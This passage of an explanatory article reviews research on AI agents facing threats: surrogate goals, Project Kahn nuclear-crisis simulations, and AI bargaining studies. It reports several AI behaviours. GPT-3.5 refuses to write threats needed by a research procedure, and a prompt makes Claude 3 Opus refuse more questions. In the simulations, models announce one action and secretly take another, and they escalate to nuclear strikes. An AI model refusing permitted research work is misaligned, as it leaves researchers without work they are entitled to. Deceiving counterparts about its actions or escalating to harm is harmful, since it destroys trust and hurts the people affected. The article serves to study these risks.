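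The researchers instead subtract the amount that chance is expected to add. If the agent gives in to a share x of n ordinary threats and a share y of n surrogate threats, the corrected estimate is

(x − y)² − x(1 − x)/(n − 1) − y(1 − y)/(n − 1).

If the agent gives in 14 times out of 20 to one threat and 12 times out of 20 to the other, the squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is about 0.024, so the estimate is −0.014. A true squared difference can't be negative, but negative estimates are needed to offset the scenarios in which chance makes the gap look too large, so that the average over many scenarios is right. Oesterheld and colleagues would have preferred to use the plain difference, which is easier to interpret, but they knew of no unbiased way to estimate it.

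The correction removes the bias but not the noise. If an agent gave in about half the time in every scenario, a test on all 101 scenarios could not reliably distinguish a perfect match from a typical gap of 8 percentage points. With the 32 scenarios used to test the fine-tuned models, that figure would be about 11 points. The noise is much smaller in scenarios where the agent almost always gives in or almost always refuses.

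### Results by method

Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely, with the three-step procedure a close second. The prompt alone did much worse. The last column of the table gives the typical change, in percentage points, in the agent's choices when nobody is making a threat.

| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Effect on ordinary threats | Effect on pointless threats | Change when there is no threat |
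|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Poor | Responses changed | Varied between models | Just over 5 with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | No detectable change | Performed well | About 9 |
| Three steps | Close second | No detectable change | Performed well | 1 to 5, depending on the model |

The no-threat column comes from a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which banknotes might burn. The fire would be an accident in 950 of them, and in the other 266 somebody plans to burn the money, most often as performance art. An agent with a well-made surrogate goal should treat these situations as it did before it had the goal. The three-step procedure does best on these scenarios because it leaves a text unchanged unless it detects a threat, so the deciding agent has no special instructions about burning money.

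The procedure's second step requires the model to write a threat, which GPT-3.5 refused to do so often that the researchers had usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. GPT-3.5 was also the only model they fine-tuned, so the comparison between the two leading methods is partly a comparison between models. The version with a fine-tuned rewriter, also built on GPT-3.5, allows a fairer comparison, but the researchers had only 30 scenarios left to test it on.

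The effect of a surrogate goal on the models' other work depended on the method used. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The prompt sometimes lowered scores sharply, as it did for Claude 3 Opus, mostly because the model refused more questions. The similarly capable GPT-4 was unaffected. None of the methods much changed the models' answers to 197 statements about goals and personality, such as a desire for power.

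Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure overall. The models they tested, from 2023 and 2024, were several generations old when the paper appeared. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes when rewriting threats, but the same progress would help a threatener find the mistakes that remain.

### Why a close match can hide a large loss

A mean squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. If Bob's agent gives in to Alice's 40-dollar demand 3 points too often, his expected concession rises by 1.20 dollars, which is small compared with the 12 dollars a perfect surrogate saves him. An error of the same size in the other direction costs him far more, because Alice can choose which threat to make.

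| How often the agent yields to burning money | Alice's better threat | Bob | Alice | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | Burning money | −29.20 | +23.80 | 5.40 |
| 70% (a perfect match) | Either | −28 if she burns money | +22 | 6 if she burns money |
| 67% | Advertisements | −40 | +22 | 18 |

At 67%, Alice would expect only 20.20 dollars from threatening to burn money, so she goes back to the advertisements and Bob loses all his protection. The two errors count equally in the mean squared difference, but one costs Bob 1.20 dollars and the other 12 dollars. If his agent made each error half the time, he would lose 34.60 dollars on average and keep less than half of the benefit.

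This assumes that Alice knows the agent's rates in each situation and will switch threats to gain 1.80 dollars. Bob can protect himself by setting a higher target for how often his agent yields to surrogate threats. If the target were 73% and the agent's errors stayed within 3 points, Alice would never have a reason to go back to the advertisements. The margin would cost Bob 1.20 dollars on average. To choose such a margin, a developer would need to know the size and direction of the errors, and squaring the errors discards their direction.

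Averaging can also hide a large gap in a single scenario. A score of 0.001 could come from a gap of 3 percentage points in every scenario, or from a perfect match in 100 scenarios and a gap of 32 points in one other. A threatener who found that scenario could exploit it repeatedly. On a 40-dollar demand, the expected concession there could be almost 13 dollars too high.

The experiment also has no agent in Alice's role. The threat is a fixed text, so there is no threatener who can change the demand, choose a different threat or decide whether to follow through. The experiment therefore measures a change in the target's refusal rate and holds everything else in the loss constant. It does not show whether a real threatener would switch to the surrogate.

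When the right response to a surrogate threat is unclear, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest directly measuring how much other agents can extract with surrogate threats and with ordinary ones. For example, Bob might answer negative advertisements with a positive campaign, but he has no obvious equivalent response if Alice burns money. A threat that draws in a third party raises a similar problem.

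To account for threateners that look for weaknesses, researchers could reward an agent for whatever it extracts from Bob's agent, first when it can make only ordinary threats and then when it can also make surrogate ones. The difference in how much Bob gives up would estimate the surrogate's expected bargaining loss. To estimate the joint loss, they would also have to let the agent carry out its threats and record how much each side loses.

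### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

The threatener makes its own decisions in Project Kahn, a set of simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in disputes over territory. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced an action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from what it had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities.

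The models made 285 explicit threats to do something if the opponent took a certain step. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn 77 times (27%) and held firm or escalated the other 208 times (73%). The 73% is the closest figure in these studies to a refusal rate between AI agents, but the 27% probably overstates how often they yielded, because de-escalating only meant choosing a less aggressive action. Eight of the 30 options were real concessions, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions.

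Measuring the effect of the threats would also require the rate of de-escalation on turns when nobody had made a threat. The 27% figure also mainly describes one model, GPT-5.2, which made 241 of the 285 threats. It often failed to carry them out, and its opponents learned to discount them.

If Bob's agent gave in only 27% of the time, Alice would expect to lose $3.80 by threatening him instead of gaining $22, and the expected joint loss would rise from $18 to $43.80. Alice would then have good reason to stop making threats. GPT-5.2 kept making them, perhaps because abandoning a threat would harm only its reputation.

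The announcements offer some evidence about follow-through.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the announcement | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action was milder | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Action was more aggressive | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |

These rates cover all announcements, most of which were not conditional threats, so they do not estimate the chance that a threatener follows through after a refusal. GPT-5.2, for example, failed to carry out many of its threats, yet it had the highest match rate in the table because it usually announced restrained actions and then took them. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At higher levels, in 60% to 70% of cases, it went further than it had announced, so a target who took its announcements literally would have underestimated the harm.

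Using a nuclear weapon worked no better than threatening to use one. Opponents de-escalated after 18% of tactical nuclear strikes by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another. The games between copies of the same model fit poorly with Schelling's observation that a more certain threat is less likely to need carrying out. Two copies of Claude that rated each other as highly credible reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and finished the game on the seventh. Two equally credible copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing played one game, so this is only weak evidence that credibility can speed up a conflict as well as prevent one.

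The simulations do not measure the joint loss. Payne decided the winner by territory, and any territory one side gained, the other lost. A nuclear exchange weakened both sides' forces, but the score did not otherwise count the destruction. The instructions also encouraged the models to stand firm. Payne told them in one scenario that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that failing to strike first would mean certain destruction. Agents with such instructions may refuse to give in far more often than they would in a dispute over advertising.

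A single measurement of an agent's refusal rate may not be reliable, because a deadline can change how the agent behaves. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all its games against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games. When the game had a fixed last turn, it won 75% of the time and used them in every game. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects, but a developer who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended disputes would still have badly misjudged it.

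Payne's games had no human players for comparison, but he cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a follow-up published in August 2026, notes that all of Payne's simulations were in English and investigates whether prompts in other languages can make a model more restrained.

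### Deals that leave value unclaimed

In commercial negotiation, which is closer to Alice and Bob's situation, agents usually reach a deal, but often an inefficient one. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tests language models as buyers and sellers. It scales the two sides' gains so that the best possible total is 1, and counts a deal as efficient if the total is at least 0.95. The models reached agreement easily, but only 21.2% of Claude's deals and 14.5% of GPT-5.4's were efficient.

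The expected loss from conflict would be close to zero for such agents, because their bargaining seldom fails. Most of their joint loss comes from inefficient deals, which only Hammond and colleagues' broader definition would count as conflict. This loss need not involve threats, so these figures cannot be used to estimate losses from extortion.

How the gains are divided also matters to each principal. The study counts a deal as fair if the product of the two sides' gains is at least 0.20, which in a fully efficient deal means that each side gets at least about 28%. About 8% of each model's outcomes were both fair and efficient. Claude reached efficient deals more often than GPT-5.4, so a larger share of its efficient deals were lopsided.

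Some of the missing value may be impossible to recover when valuations are private, and *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem on this point. A fair test would therefore compare agents with others in the same position, as well as with a perfect deal. In the 2025 study's game, 216 people, a group of language-model agents and a group of specialised statistical agents trade coloured chips with private values. All three groups start from the same randomly drawn holdings, so their results can be compared.

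*From Chats to Markets* also includes a small test of exploitation, similar to the extraction test that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest. A scripted buyer offers the full asking price but slips an outrageous clause into the contract, such as a right to refunds for a century or a rent frozen for life. Sellers run by GPT-5.4 and by Qwen3-VL-32B, a smaller open model, consistently spotted and refused these clauses. Unlike the scripted buyer, a real exploiter would try subtler clauses once the obvious ones had failed.

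### What researchers propose to measure

Testing every possible dispute is impractical, so some researchers want to measure the tendencies that make costly conflict more likely. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* sets out such a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose main concern is that conflict between advanced AI systems could cause suffering on a vast scale. The table lists several tendencies from the plan and the part of the loss each would probably affect.

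| Tendency | Part of the loss it would probably affect |
|---|---|
| Making large threats | Harm from an executed threat |
| Escalating conflicts | Chance that a refusal leads to harm |
| Punitiveness, or punishing wrongdoers out of proportion | Chance of execution and size of the harm |
| Spite, or wanting to frustrate what others want | Chance of execution, and whether a surrogate works |
| Vengefulness, or spite towards those who seem to have done wrong | Chance of execution after a refusal |
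| Tolerance of risk | Size of demands and refusal rate |

Spite matters especially for surrogate goals. If Alice enjoys harming Bob, the advertisements cost her less on balance than burning the same sum, as they would if they won her future business. The surrogate threat would then deflect her only if it were cheaper. If she valued each dollar of harm to him at more than 50 cents, she would want to run the advertisements whether or not he gave in.

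Taylor also wants to find out where these tendencies come from. Possible causes include prompts that tell a model to be strategic, training in zero-sum games, and stories about spiteful people in the training text. One planned experiment, which is directly relevant to refusal policies, will test whether training a model to resist exploitation also makes it more punitive. If it does, an agent that Bob trained to stand up to Alice might be more dangerous when it makes its own demands.

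The hardest problem is showing that a measurement predicts anything, because nobody can stage a realistic conflict between two very powerful AI systems and check the forecast. Taylor proposes checking instead whether different measures of the same tendency agree, whether small changes in wording alter the results, and which measure best predicts behaviour in new settings. Developers could also train models directly to score well, but she warns that this would make the scores much less useful as measurements.

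An agent that always gave in would score well on a measure of conflict alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, therefore asks researchers to account for exploitability. The tendencies of interest are those that lead to good outcomes for both sides even when some of the other agents try to exploit them.

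The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda adds tests of whether models would use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Some of the planned tests check whether models recommend commitments incompatible with an SPI, overlook an SPI when one is clearly advisable, or rush into a high-stakes commitment without investigating the alternatives. Others check whether models can recognise an SPI from a definition, reason correctly about the other side's incentives, and distinguish settled questions from disputed ones. In the researchers' informal experience so far, models reason poorly about SPIs even when given a lot of background material.

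The tests will start with conversations, then move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then to richer simulations, including Project Kahn. Tests in Project Kahn would offer an SPI, which requires no concession, to models that never chose a concession in Payne's games.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones. It also worries that correcting the failures could backfire, for example by making models so slow to commit that they miss the chance to adopt an SPI, so it plans to focus on narrow, unambiguous mistakes and leave broader bargaining behaviour alone.
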